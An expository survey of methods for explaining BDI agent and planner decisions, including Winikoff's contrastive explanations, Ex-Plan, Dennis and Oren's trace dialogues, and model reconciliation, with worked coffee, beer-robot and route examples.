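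The second answer includes the drawback of the choice, but the algorithm doesn't always report drawbacks. In another example, the agent starts near the shop and values quality and price equally. It explains that the shop is better than the office and the kitchen on quality and distance, but doesn't mention that the shop is the only option that costs money, even though price matters more to the agent than distance.

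A more basic problem with valuings is that the preference reported by Winikoff's formula is based on the fact that the agent didn't take an available option, not on the annotations. Even if the selection function had picked an option at random, the answer would still include "I preferred the kitchen to the shop".

The card example shows how this can go wrong. Jo cares most about real coffee, so an agent with money should have gone to the shop. Instead it goes to the kitchen, and the formula reports a preference for kitchen coffee. That report is true only if price or distance was allowed to outweigh quality. If a bug caused the trip, the agent would be presenting the bug as a preference.

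A selection function that computes its choices from the annotations would remove this gap. In 2017, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, designed one for a robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. The person has four values: desire (getting the meal they want), health, wealth and sustainability. Each has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The programmer annotates plans with their effects, so that eating pizza lowers health by 5 and eating a frozen meal raises it by 10. A solver then looks for the combination of plans that minimises

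```
the sum, over all values v, of
    salience(v) × max(target(v) − level(v), 0)²
```

Salience is how much a value matters for the goal at hand. A value at or above its target contributes nothing, and squaring the shortfall makes a large one count for much more than a small one. Values are useful for explanation because a few stable ones can account for many different decisions. Someone who knows that health is well below its target can make sense of the robot's choice of dinner and perhaps predict that it will suggest walking to the shop.

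Cranefield and colleagues left explanations to future work, but their annotations let a reader check a decision. In one scenario, all targets are 100 and all four values are equally salient. The table gives the levels before the meal and those that two of the options would produce, calculated from the published effects.

| | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
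| Before the meal | 110 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 9,300 |
| Pizza from a local shop | 130 | 47 | 60 | 28.5 | 9,521 |
| Frozen meal | 120 | 60 | 73 | 35 | 6,554 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza, but by their formula the frozen meal is better. It leaves health, wealth and sustainability closer to their targets, and desire is above its target with either meal. Anyone with the annotations can see that the stated values don't account for the choice, though the cause may be a misprint in one of the published numbers.

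The same example shows that an option's own annotation may not contain the reason for choosing it. The robot can order from a local pizza shop or from a cheaper, less sustainable multinational. Both options have the same annotation, an increase of 20 in desire. The differences in cost and sustainability come from a later part of the tree, where the robot fetches the pizza. Comparing only the two options would therefore give no reason to prefer either, so an explainer would have to add up the effects of everything that follows from each choice, as the solver does. Winikoff and colleagues avoid this problem in the coffee example because their annotations cover each option as a whole.

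### The programmer's part in the answer

These explanations come entirely from a tree that somebody wrote. Different trees can produce the same behaviour, and Harbers and colleagues point out that such trees may produce different explanations. In the coffee example, changing one node's type is enough to change the explanation. Suppose the programmer makes getStaffCard a "sone" node that lists the agent's own card before a colleague's. The agent still fetches its own card whenever it has one, but "sone" nodes produce no valuings, so the answer no longer includes a preference for its own card and has five factors instead of six.

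Which version is right depends on how the agent chooses. The agent described earlier takes the first plan in its file, where the shop is at the top, so its getCoffee node should be "sone". If asked why it went to the shop, it would report that it wanted shop coffee and had money. This is accurate but omits the fact that the shop came first in the list. With a "one" node, the agent would add that it preferred the shop to the other available options, which would be false because it has no preferences. The algorithm can't detect this mistake because it takes the node's type as given.

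Names also matter. Harbers and colleagues advise developers to use meaningful goals and beliefs, since users will see them in explanations. A goal called "plan2" might work in the program, but users would learn nothing from "I wanted to do plan2". The rule that removes choice nodes makes uninformative names a bigger problem, because it drops "I wanted coffee" on the assumption that the name of the option below it is more informative.

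A goal's name can sound sensible and still be wrong. Winikoff tested the method on a search-and-rescue drone that can guide emergency workers or deliver supplies to them. In one scenario, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies and hands them over, but its full explanation includes "I have a task to guide the first responder". Software selected the factors from a goal-plan tree and a person put them into English, so the error could have come from either the tree or the wording. Testing the drone's behaviour would not have revealed the mistake, because it delivered the supplies as it should have.

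Values require still more work by hand. Someone has to decide that eating toast lowers health by 10 points and that walking to the pizza shop raises it by 4, and then set a salience for every value and goal. These numbers have no natural unit, and the agent's stated reasons are only as good as the numbers. The coffee tree has annotations for the three sources of coffee but none for the two cards, so the agent can report that it preferred its own card but not why.

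### How long the answer gets

Even with a tree as small as the coffee example, a question about a staff card yields six factors, which is a lot. This is because every option the agent didn't take at a "one" node adds a factor, either a belief if the option was unavailable or a valuing if it was available. The chosen option adds its condition, and also a desire if it is a goal rather than an action. Here, getCoffee has three options and contributes four factors, and getStaffCard has two options and contributes the other two.

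The same arithmetic gives at least 17 factors for an action below three such choices with five options each, plus any preconditions. If the programmer adds a new vending machine to the coffee tree, every answer about getting coffee becomes one factor longer, even for people who have never heard of the machine. Answers about later steps also tend to accumulate preconditions from earlier ones.

Winikoff measured the growth on 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes. He modelled their size and shape on the 22-node tree for Harbers and colleagues' pancake cook, so they aren't unrealistically large. Some of the full explanations had 25 factors. By comparison, when Harbers and colleagues asked eight Navy instructors to explain a character's actions in their own words, none of the 88 explanations had more than two elements. Long explanations are quick to compute, since Winikoff and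 colleagues' algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the tree.

Some of the extra length is repetition. When Winikoff's pancake robot takes the ingredients out of the cupboard, its full explanation includes the statements that it hasn't collected the ingredients, that it hasn't collected everything it needs, and that it wants to collect everything it needs.

Winikoff's formula also reports factors that had no influence on the choice. Suppose the agent always puts quality first, and goes to the shop on a day when no staff card is available. The formula reports the missing card because it made the kitchen unavailable, but the agent would have gone to the shop anyway, since the shop's coffee is better. Debrief's method of deleting one item and repeating the decision would show that the card made no difference. The annotations could show this too, if the formula compared each unavailable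 option with the chosen one and reported only those the agent would have preferred, instead of reporting them all.

The fixed patterns seem to go too far in cutting every answer down to a single factor. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that such explanations are too short, and that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. If the recipient names a foil, the agent can also leave out any factor that doesn't bear on that alternative.

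## Answering "why this rather than that?"

A foil shows the agent which part of its decision the recipient finds surprising. Someone who asks "why did you fetch your own card rather than borrow one?" has accepted that the agent is getting coffee from the kitchen and wants to know only about the cards. In Winikoff's method, the agent therefore removes from the full explanation of its action every factor that doesn't bear on why it didn't choose the foil. Winikoff knew of no earlier method that did this for the actions of BDI agents. The closest, by Jasinski and colleagues, explained why an agent had selected one goal rather than another.

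### What the filter removes

The filter depends on where the action X and the foil F are in the goal-plan tree. Let C be the lowest node that is above both of them, which is where the path to X and the path to F separate. The filter then limits each kind of factor in the full formula:

```
D: N            goals above X, but not those that are also above F

B: p            preconditions of X, but not of earlier actions
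B: cond(N)      conditions on X and on goals above X,
                but not on goals that are also above F
B: not cond(M)  options that were unavailable at C,
                or at a choice between C and X

V: M < N        options that were available but not taken at C,
                or at a choice between C and X
```

The agent would have had the goals above C whether it did X or F, so they can't explain the difference. The choice at C has to stay, because that is where the paths to X and F split. If C is a "sone" node, where the agent takes the first option that applies, the filter also removes the options listed before the foil's.

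Winikoff justifies dropping the preconditions of earlier actions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A cooperative questioner asks about the earliest unexpected action, so the agent can assume that the steps before it need no explanation.

The full answer to "why did you do getOwnCard?" had six factors. If the foil is getOthersCard, C is getStaffCard and only two of the six factors remain.

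| Factor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | Removed | The goal is above both cards |
| B: ownCard | Kept | It is the condition on the action itself |
| B: staffCardAvailable | Removed | It is the condition on a goal above both cards |
| B: not annInOffice | Removed | It concerns the choice of coffee, which is above C |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | Kept | It concerns the choice at C |
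| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | Removed | It concerns the choice of coffee, which is above C |

In English, the agent answers: "I had my own card, and I preferred using it to borrowing a colleague's."

The answer is this short because the two paths separate near the bottom of the tree. If the recipient asks why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop, C is getCoffee, at the top of the tree, so Winikoff's formula keeps all six factors. The agent would report that Ann was out and that it preferred its own card to a colleague's, although neither is relevant to the shop. The formula keeps a factor for every unavailable or rejected option at C and at the choices below it, without checking whether that option contains the foil. *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 follow-up by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, describes a stricter filter that keeps only factors about alternatives relevant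 to the foil, but refers back to Winikoff's formula for the details.

A filter also can't add reasons that are missing from the full explanation. When the coffee agent goes to the shop only because that plan comes first in its file, its full explanation doesn't mention the order of the plans, so the filtered answer to "why not the kitchen?" doesn't either.

### When the questioner names no foil

People often leave the foil unstated. Winikoff therefore considers every valid foil and includes any factor that appears in the answer for at least one of them. A valid foil should be an action that the agent didn't do but could have done instead of X. To check this exactly, a program would have to explore the different ways the agent could have behaved, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The paths to X and F must separate at a choice node, and each action must be a possible first step of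 its own option.

By this test, getOwnCard has three valid foils: getOthersCard, goto(office) and goto(shop). The office counts even though Ann was out, which is sensible because the questioner may not have known that. But the office and the shop each keep all six factors, so the union also has six. The agent avoids leaving out anything the questioner wanted, but its answer is no shorter than before.

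Walking to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the kitchen option begins with fetching a card and goto(kitchen) therefore can't be its first step. With no foils, there are no answers to combine, so the explanation is empty. This fits the assumption that people ask about the earliest surprising action, since anyone surprised by the walk to the kitchen could have asked about the card. However, a colleague who meets the agent in the corridor may not know about the card. An agent could give its full explanation in such cases, but the formula doesn't provide for that.

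Guessing one foil produces a shorter answer, but the guess may be wrong. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the pancake robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains that it has a spatula, which answers why it didn't toss the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why the robot was already flipping the pancake needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason. Winikoff suggests this is one reason participants in his experiment preferred the full explanation in this scenario.

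The search-and-rescue drone gives an even less helpful answer. It has accepted a request to guide a rescue worker, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it wasn't at the charging station. Anyone who expected it to help the rescue worker needed to know about the battery. Unlike the pancake robot's answer, this one includes its foil, charging, so the recipient can tell that the drone has answered a different question. Winikoff recommends making sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user name it.

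### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff measured the saving on the 1,000 random trees described earlier, which were at most five levels deep with up to five children per node. Choices alternated with sets of steps, as in a typical BDI program. For every action in a tree, the test program generated a run in which the agent did that action, and set the conditions on the other options to true or false to match the agent's choices. It then compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil.

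Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same, so the reduction in length kept growing. This makes sense, because each further choice above C lengthens the full explanation but doesn't affect the contrastive one. Winikoff also found substantial reductions on two trees that he didn't generate, a lift controller and a logistics application from a competition for BDI agents.

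He wrote his own tree generator partly because an existing one, by Yao and Wu, produces trees so regular that all the contrastive explanations for any one tree would have had the same length.

The test covers only questions that name a valid foil. It doesn't show how long the answers are when the agent has to combine every valid foil, and it leaves out actions like goto(kitchen) that have no valid foil. Because the conditions in a random tree have no meaning, the test can measure how many factors remain but not whether they are the ones a person would want.

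### The robot that ordered beer

Winikoff's method reports which conditions mattered, but not what made them true or false. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), look for the event in the trace that ruled out the foil. In their main example, a robot's owner asks for a beer, and the robot goes to the fridge and then places an online order. The owner wants to know why the robot did order(beer,5) rather than get(beer).

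The program has seven plans, and these four matter here:

```
p2  +stock(beer,0) : true
        <- -available(beer,fridge).

p3  +!has(owner,beer) : not has(beer) & available(beer,fridge) & at(fridge)
        <- open(fridge); get(beer); !has(owner,beer).

p4  +!has(owner,beer) : not at(fridge)
        <- move_towards(fridge); !has(owner,beer).

p5  +!has(owner,beer) : at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)
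        <- order(beer,5).
```

The minus sign in p2 removes a belief. The belief has(beer) in p3 means the robot is holding a beer, and has(owner,beer) is the goal that the owner has one.

Ex-Plan finds its answer in four steps.

1. It identifies the plan that produced the action. If the trace links actions to plans, it follows the link. Otherwise it searches backwards for the last plan selected in the same intention. The result here is p5.
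2. It looks through the plan library for plans that contain the foil. Only p3 contains get(beer). If there were several, Ex-Plan would take the one whose preconditions were most similar to those of the real plan. A plan's preconditions are its trigger and everything in its context condition. One possible measure of similarity is the number of preconditions the two plans share, divided by the number of different preconditions they have between them.
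3. It subtracts the real plan's preconditions from the foil plan's. This leaves whatever the foil plan required and the real plan did not.
4. For each remaining condition, it searches backwards from the moment the agent selected the real plan. It looks for the last event that affected the condition, and reports that event if it left the condition unsatisfied.

The output for each condition is a short trail of that event, the selection of the real plan, and the action. Unlike Debrief, Ex-Plan never reruns the agent, so the amount of work depends mainly on the length of the trace.

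One can check the subtraction against the printed plans:

```
p3:           +!has(owner,beer), not has(beer),
              available(beer,fridge), at(fridge)
p5:           +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
              not available(beer,fridge)

p3 minus p5:  not has(beer), available(beer,fridge)
```

Davies and Esfandiari give available(beer,fridge) as the only result, but the subtraction also yields "not has(beer)". The omission doesn't affect the final answer, because step 4 removes the extra condition. The robot could have failed to satisfy "not has(beer)" only if it had come to believe that it was holding a beer, and no event in the published excerpt of the trace adds that belief. An event that removes available(beer,fridge) does appear, shortly before the order:

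| Reasoning cycle | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The robot gains the belief at(fridge) |
| 8 | It loses the belief available(beer,fridge) |
| 8 | It gains the belief stock(beer,0) |
| 8 | It selects p5 |
| 8 | It does order(beer,5) |
| 9 | It selects p2 |

Davies and Esfandiari attribute the change to what the robot perceived at the fridge. A reader of the program could easily attribute it to p2 instead, because when the stock reaches zero, p2 removes the belief that beer is available. The trace also rules out this explanation, since the robot selected p2 only in cycle 9, after it had lost the belief and placed the order.

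### A set of reasons or a dated event

Davies and Esfandiari compare the two methods on this example. They expect Winikoff's to return a single belief, that no beer was available in the fridge. His published formula would give a slightly longer answer, because it removes goals that are above both X and F but doesn't remove individual beliefs that two context conditions have in common. It would therefore keep the whole condition of p5, including at(fridge). Still, both methods identify the lack of beer as the reason. The owner probably doesn't need to know more, but a developer who suspects a faulty sensor would want to find out when the belief changed.

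*AgentSpeaX* partly combines the two, since Winikoff and colleagues attach a time to every factor. The time records when the belief or goal contributed to the decision, not when it arose. For the beer robot, it would show that the robot had no belief that beer was available when it selected p5, but not that it had just lost that belief. Jason takes the first applicable plan, but the method reports a preference only if it has separate information about preferences, so it should not present the order of the plans as a preference. The published case study uses a plain why-question, so it doesn't test the method with a foil.

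Ex-Plan's reliance on events also means that it can miss a condition that was false from the beginning. When step 4 finds no event that made a condition fail, it drops the condition, which is right if the condition held. But suppose the robot had never believed that there was beer in the fridge. It would still have ordered some, because p5 requires only that the belief be missing. The trace would contain no event removing the belief, so Ex-Plan would drop the condition that had blocked p3 and have nothing to report. It could distinguish the two cases by also checking what the agent believed when it selected the plan.

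The subtraction also yields no explanation when the foil was available and the agent chose something else. If the coffee agent has money but goes to the kitchen, the subtraction leaves only haveMoney, which was true. Winikoff's formula would give a preference for kitchen coffee as the reason, whether or not the agent has that preference. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit and say that the trace would need to record why the agent selected one applicable plan over another.

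Ex-Plan was also tried on a cleaning robot and a self-driving car. The cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. Its plan for the dining room required that room to be next and to be free of heavy foot traffic. Ex-Plan finds an event for each condition: the robot learned that the dining room was crowded, and it dropped the belief that the dining room was next. Ex-Plan gives these as two separate trails, although the first event led to the second.

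The car turns left at a junction where it normally turns right. To turn right, it had to believe that right was the chosen route, and Ex-Plan reports that this belief was removed. This is close to telling a passenger that the car turned left because it was no longer going to turn right. A more useful answer would be that the car reconsidered its route because it had learned of heavy traffic to the right. Ex-Plan can follow the trail back to the plan that changed a belief and the event that triggered that plan, but only if the trace contains the necessary links.

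In all three scenarios, an unmet precondition ruled out the foil, which is the situation Ex-Plan handles best. An earlier choice can also rule out a foil, and then the method may give the wrong reason. Suppose the coffee agent chooses the kitchen while Ann is in her office, and Ann leaves before the agent decides which card to use. A colleague asks why it fetched its card rather than going to Ann's office. Ex-Plan starts its search at the moment the agent selected the plan for the card, finds that Ann had just left, and reports her departure. But the agent had already decided against the office while she was still there. Winikoff's formula avoids this mistake by going up the tree to the choice of coffee and checking what was true when the agent reached that choice. Davies and Esfandiari accept that Ex-Plan doesn't fully handle foils connected so indirectly to the real plan.

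Ex-Plan also assumes that the plan library doesn't change after the program starts. If a Jason agent acquired its plan for the foil only after the action, the right answer would be that it had no such plan at the time, but Ex-Plan would look for an unmet precondition. Winikoff's method has a similar weakness because it takes a single tree as given.

Beliefs that the agent infers from rules also cause difficulty, because they can change without any entry in the trace. The beer robot's daily limit is a rule in the original program, according to yan-elena's code repository *Domestic robot example*, but the version that Davies and Esfandiari print omits it. If their version had the limit, and the robot refused to fetch a beer because the owner had reached it, the trace might contain the deliveries but not when the limit took effect. Davies and Esfandiari suggest recording changes to inferred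 beliefs in the trace as well.

Unlike Winikoff's method, Ex-Plan can't answer a question that doesn't name a foil. Davies and Esfandiari propose that a later version could suggest foils, such as the other plans that were applicable at the time or the plan the agent usually selects for the same trigger. It might also use a model of what the questioner expected to be true.

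## Finding where the recipient's picture differs from the agent's

People usually have a reason for expecting the foil. A colleague who is surprised that the coffee agent went to the shop may believe that Ann was in her office, or may think that the agent always tries free coffee first. "Ann was out" explains the trip only to a colleague with the first belief. An explainer can therefore look for where the recipient's picture is wrong and correct it, instead of starting with all the agent's reasons and cutting them down.

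The agent and the recipient can question each other until they find where their pictures differ. Alternatively, the agent can start from a description of what the recipient believes and calculate which corrections would make its action look sensible.

### Comparing two traces by dialogue

Louise Dennis and Nir Oren designed a dialogue for two participants who each hold a trace of the same BDI agent. One participant is normally the agent, whose trace records what happened. The other is a person, whose trace is what they think happened, including the agent's plans, perceptions and actions. Neither knows the other's trace at first, and each answer reveals a little more of it.

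The agent's program is in SimpleBDI, a stripped-down language in which each plan has a condition, some belief changes, at most one action and a priority. Goals are ordinary beliefs. On every cycle, the agent executes the highest-priority plan whose condition holds. If both participants apply these rules correctly, their traces can differ only because they assume different initial beliefs, plans, priorities or perceptions. The dialogue searches for such a difference using these moves:

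| Move | Permitted replies |
|---|---|
| Why did A not happen? | It did; or: why do you think A happened? |
| Why did A happen? | It didn't; or: the agent selected plan P, which includes A |
| The agent selected plan P | Accept; ask why; say that P is not in the library; say that the agent selected plan Q instead. Once both plans are on the table, a participant can also claim that one has priority |
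| Why did the agent select P? | State each belief in P's condition and the period when it held |
| Belief B held during this period | Accept; ask why; say that B did not hold for some of that time |
| Belief B did not hold during this period | Accept; ask why |
| Why did B hold, or not hold? | Report a perception, or name the plan that added or removed B |

Accepting a statement ends discussion of that point. Reporting a perception does too, because perceptions come from outside the program and the trace contains no further explanation for them. Nobody may make the same move twice.

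Dennis and Oren's main example is a Mars rover that has to drive to a waypoint and then on to a place where it will drill for a sample. It drives only if it believes that the terrain is safe. The rover stops at the waypoint, and the dialogue goes like this:

1. The human asks why the rover did not make the second drive at time 17.
2. The rover asks why the human thinks it did.
3. The human replies that the rover selected the plan for the second drive at time 16.
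4. The rover asks why it would have selected that plan.
5. The human states that the rover was at the waypoint from time 14 to 16, and the rover agrees.
6. The human states that the rover had the goal of reaching the drilling site from time 11 to 16, and the rover agrees.
7. The human states that the terrain was safe from time 6 to 16. The rover replies that it was not safe from time 15 onwards.
8. The human asks why, and the rover reports that it perceived the change at time 15.

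Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue that starts with a why-question about an action must end if there are finitely many plans and conditions. After at most a few exchanges about the same moment, a reply either closes the point or refers to an earlier time, and the dialogue can't go back past time zero. They also prove that if the two traces contain different actions at some moment, some dialogue will end at an unknown plan, a difference in priority or a perception. If the traces are identical, no dialogue will turn up a disagreement. But a dialogue can also find no disagreement when the traces differ, because it covers only what bears on the question. To confirm that two traces agree completely, the participants might have to go through them in full.

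The proofs don't guarantee a short conversation. Dennis and Oren describe the complexity as polynomial in the size of the plan library and the plans' conditions, but the limit they derive on the number of moves is

```
g^(T × k)     g = beliefs in a plan's condition
              T = time steps
              k = plans in the library
```

This grows exponentially with the number of plans. With three beliefs per condition, ten time steps and five plans, it is about 7 × 10^23. Real dialogues are far shorter (the rover's takes 12 moves), but many that the program generated contained digressions. Dennis and Oren chose which examples to publish based on whether the dialogues made sense. Their remedy is for participants to ask "why?" only about statements they disagree with.

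### What the dialogue finds and who learns it

An agent that searched only its own trace, as Ex-Plan does, could probably have found the rover's lost belief without asking the human. The dialogue is more useful when the trace alone doesn't show what is puzzling the recipient. Suppose the coffee agent lists the shop first in its file and a colleague thinks the kitchen comes first. Winikoff's formula leaves out the order of the plans, but the dialogue includes a move for it. The dialogue's rules also let a participant report that a belief was absent at time zero, so the dialogue can handle a belief that was missing from the start, which Ex-Plan does not detect.

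However, the agent may find the difference when the person who asked the question doesn't. In another of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot inspects some barrels, and the human asks why it didn't inspect a wall. The dialogue ends when the human says that the wall has priority. The robot's program gives the two tasks equal priority, so the robot now knows what the human has wrong, but the human doesn't. Dennis and Oren don't make telling the human part of the dialogue, but they say it would be easy to do.

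The method also requires a lot from the human, who has to name the plan they expected and say when each belief in its condition held. Dennis and Oren's "human" was a second copy of the program with different perceptions, so it could always answer. Real people forget things and misapply rules, which the method doesn't yet allow for. If someone absent-mindedly agrees that the terrain was unsafe, the dialogue stops examining that point and may miss the disagreement.

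SimpleBDI adds a further difficulty because it would split the coffee agent's three-action trip to the shop into three separate plans connected by placeholder beliefs. Unless something translated these back, the colleague might have to say whether the agent believed "b1" at time 6. Dennis and Oren acknowledge that producing meaningful dialogues for richer languages would take real work.

### Correcting a model instead of comparing traces

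In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) have the agent find where the recipient's picture differs from its own. Their agent is a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions instead of picking a plan from a library. It plans using a model, which consists of the initial state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions and effects.

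The recipient also has a model, which is their idea of the agent's model. A plan that is optimal in the agent's model may look wasteful or even impossible in the recipient's. An explanation is a set of changes to the recipient's model, such as adding "driving has the precondition that the arm is tucked in". Every change must bring the recipient's model closer to the agent's. This rules out lies, but an explanation may leave a convenient error uncorrected.

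Let H be the recipient's model and H + E the same model after the changes in E.

```
cost(plan, M) = the total cost of the plan's actions if it reaches
                the goal in model M; otherwise infinity
best(M)       = the lowest cost of any plan in M

E is complete if   cost(plan, H + E) = best(H + E)
```

The explanation is complete if, after accepting the changes, the recipient can find no better plan than the agent's. A complete explanation is contrastive even without a named foil, because it must show that the plan is at least as good as every alternative. The smallest set of changes that does this is a minimally complete explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues also accept incomplete explanations, which only bring the plan closer to optimal. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) makes completeness part of the definition.

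### Two routes to the coffee shop

Suppose the coffee agent is a planner that has to fetch coffee from the shop. It can walk through a courtyard or take a longer route along the street. The courtyard gate is locked, and a porter at the far end of the building has the key. A colleague knows the gate is locked but thinks people can walk around it. The colleague also thinks coffee is cheaper than it is.

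| Action | Cost | Precondition in the agent's model | Precondition in the colleague's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key and unlock the gate | 4 | None | None |
| Walk through the courtyard | 3 | The gate is unlocked | None |
| Walk along the street | 5 | None | None |
| Buy coffee | 3 (the colleague thinks 2) | At the shop | At the shop |

The agent takes the street. Its explanation has to change the colleague's model until that is the cheapest plan. There are two differences between the models, the missing precondition and the price of coffee, so the agent tries each change separately before trying both. Correcting the price makes both routes dearer by 1, so the courtyard still looks better. Adding the precondition is enough:

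| Plan | Agent's model | Colleague's model before | Colleague's model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard, buy coffee | Impossible | 5 | Impossible |
| Fetch key, courtyard, buy coffee | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Street, buy coffee | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The minimally complete explanation is therefore "you can't walk through the courtyard unless the gate is unlocked". The colleague still has the wrong price, but this mistake doesn't affect the choice of route. The agent's reasons for its plan would include its location, the costs of both routes and the cost of the key, but the explanation leaves them out because the colleague already knows them.

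### Small explanations and lasting ones

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the recipient learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The human doesn't know that the robot must do both before moving, or that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Saying that the arm must be tucked in before the robot moves is enough to explain why the robot tucked it in.

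Suppose the human later learns that the torso must also be low. As far as they know, the robot never lowered it, so the plan looks faulty again. A longer explanation prevents this by saying that moving requires a low torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic because no further correction can undo it. If all actions have the same cost, though, crouching now looks as good to the human as tucking in the arm, so they may still wonder why the robot didn't just crouch. A complete explanation can leave such a tie because the definition requires only that no other plan have a lower cost.

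Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. The agent tries one change, then two, and so on, and after each attempt it must solve the planning problem again to see whether its plan is now optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on models from which they had randomly removed preconditions and effects. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten, though another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds.

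How many differences the explanations could leave out depended on the domain. In the block-stacking problems, two or three of the ten differences were enough for a complete explanation, and three to five for a monotonic one. In logistics problems with five differences, a complete explanation needed four or all five. These simulated recipients only lacked information, whereas real people may also believe in preconditions and effects that don't exist.

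A faster version replaces the test for whether a plan is optimal with simpler checks. In two of the logistics problems, it returned explanations with three changes each. The smallest complete explanation had five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

Several explanations may also tie for the smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users valued some changes more than others that were equivalent in theory. An agent therefore needs some way other than counting changes to choose among equally small explanations.

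The completeness test also assumes people judge a plan by whether it is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous changes such as a draining battery, no algorithm can always find the optimal plan. An agent that settles for a decent plan would have to explain why it is good enough, which the test doesn't cover.

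### When the agent has the recipient wrong

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the agent has the recipient's model in the same format as its own. They acknowledge that in practice the agent would have to learn it. In the coffee example, the agent might go wrong in either of these ways:

- The colleague knows that the gate has to be unlocked but believes it was unlocked today. The agent explains that the gate has to be unlocked. The colleague learns nothing and still thinks that the courtyard would have cost 5 and the street 7. The agent should have said that the gate was locked.
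- The colleague doesn't know about the precondition, as the agent supposed, but thinks the key is on a nearby desk and costs 1 to fetch. After the explanation, fetching the key and taking the courtyard costs 6 in the colleague's model, which is still less than 7. The colleague now wonders why the agent didn't get the key.

The agent would treat both explanations as complete, because it checks them against its guess about what the colleague believes, not against what the colleague actually believes. It would discover that the guess was wrong only if the colleague asked again.

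In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, the colleague would say what they believed about the gate, and the agent could disagree at that point. The agent doesn't have to guess what the colleague believes, but the colleague has to do much more of the work. If the agent filled in the colleague's trace to save them the effort, it would run into the same problem as a planner with a wrong model.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the recipient can find the optimal plan as well as the planner can. That is reasonable when choosing between two routes to a shop, but a person who accepts every correction to a large logistics model may still not see why the agent's plan is the best. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, describes an agent's mental model of a person as challenging to use well, because people differ in their abilities and preferences.

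*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids the need for a guess by having the user restrict the planning problem. If the colleague asks why the agent didn't go through the courtyard, the planner adds that route as a requirement and plans again. The new plan begins with fetching the key and has a cost of 10 instead of 8. The colleague has to name the foil and work out from the new plan that the gate needed unlocking.

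### Letting the recipient mark the steps

Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, ask less of the recipient than Dennis and Oren do. The agent offers an explanation, which is a chain or tree of claims leading from premises to the claim in question. The recipient marks each part 1 or 0 to show whether they can justify it. They understand the explanation if they can justify every premise and every step from one claim to the next.

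| Feedback | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|
| A premise gets 1 | The recipient can justify it |
| A premise gets 0 | The recipient can't justify it |
| A later claim gets 1 | The recipient can follow the step that leads to it |
| A later claim gets 0, but all the claims it rests on get 1 | The recipient can't follow that step |
| A later claim gets 0, and so does a claim it rests on | Nothing about that step |

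The agent then explains either the part that failed or the original claim in another way. It rules out any explanation containing something it now knows the recipient can't justify. From the rest, it picks the one with the fewest parts it is unsure about, and if there is a tie, the one with the fewest steps.

In Luo and colleagues' example, a user asks a chatbot why they should drink more water. The chatbot first explains that the user is sick, that sickness leads to fluid loss, and that drinking replaces the fluid. The user marks these parts 1, 0, 0, which means they accept that they are sick but don't see why sickness leads to fluid loss. Explaining the physiology would take too many steps, so the chatbot instead says that being sick makes people thirsty and thirsty people should drink. The user marks every part of this explanation 1.

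Luo and colleagues prove that if the agent knows an explanation the recipient would understand, the conversation can reach one. The agent has only finitely many explanations to try, and truthful feedback will never make it discard a suitable one. The proof fails if the recipient isn't truthful. For example, a user who marks everything 1 out of politeness ends the conversation at once, even if they understood nothing.

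The method explains claims, and using it to explain actions would require an extra safeguard. Thirst and fluid loss are both good reasons to drink, so the chatbot can switch between them. If an agent had recommended water because of a rule about fluid loss, an explanation that cited thirst would be easier to follow but not faithful. The agent would have to choose only among explanations that cite what produced its action, and there may be only one. A recipient may also understand an explanation without accepting it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a police officer who understands that a driver was speeding to get to a party but doesn't accept the excuse.

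### Estimating the recipient's model from conversation

Recent work uses large language models, which are trained to process and generate text, to find out what the recipient believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers it unrealistic to assume that a robot already knows its user's mental model, because describing all of it would burden the user. Instead, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's records to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's. The robot never stores a separate model of the user, and it can also correct beliefs about the state of the world, such as where an object is, even when they don't affect which plan is best.

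How well this works probably depends on how much the question reveals about the colleague's beliefs. From "Wasn't the gate open?", the agent can tell exactly what the colleague believes. "Why did you take the street?" could reflect a missing precondition, a wrong belief about the gate or a wrong idea of the distance, so the language model would have to rely on common misunderstandings to predict which it is. If the robot takes its corrections from its own records, a wrong prediction should make the answer irrelevant, not false.

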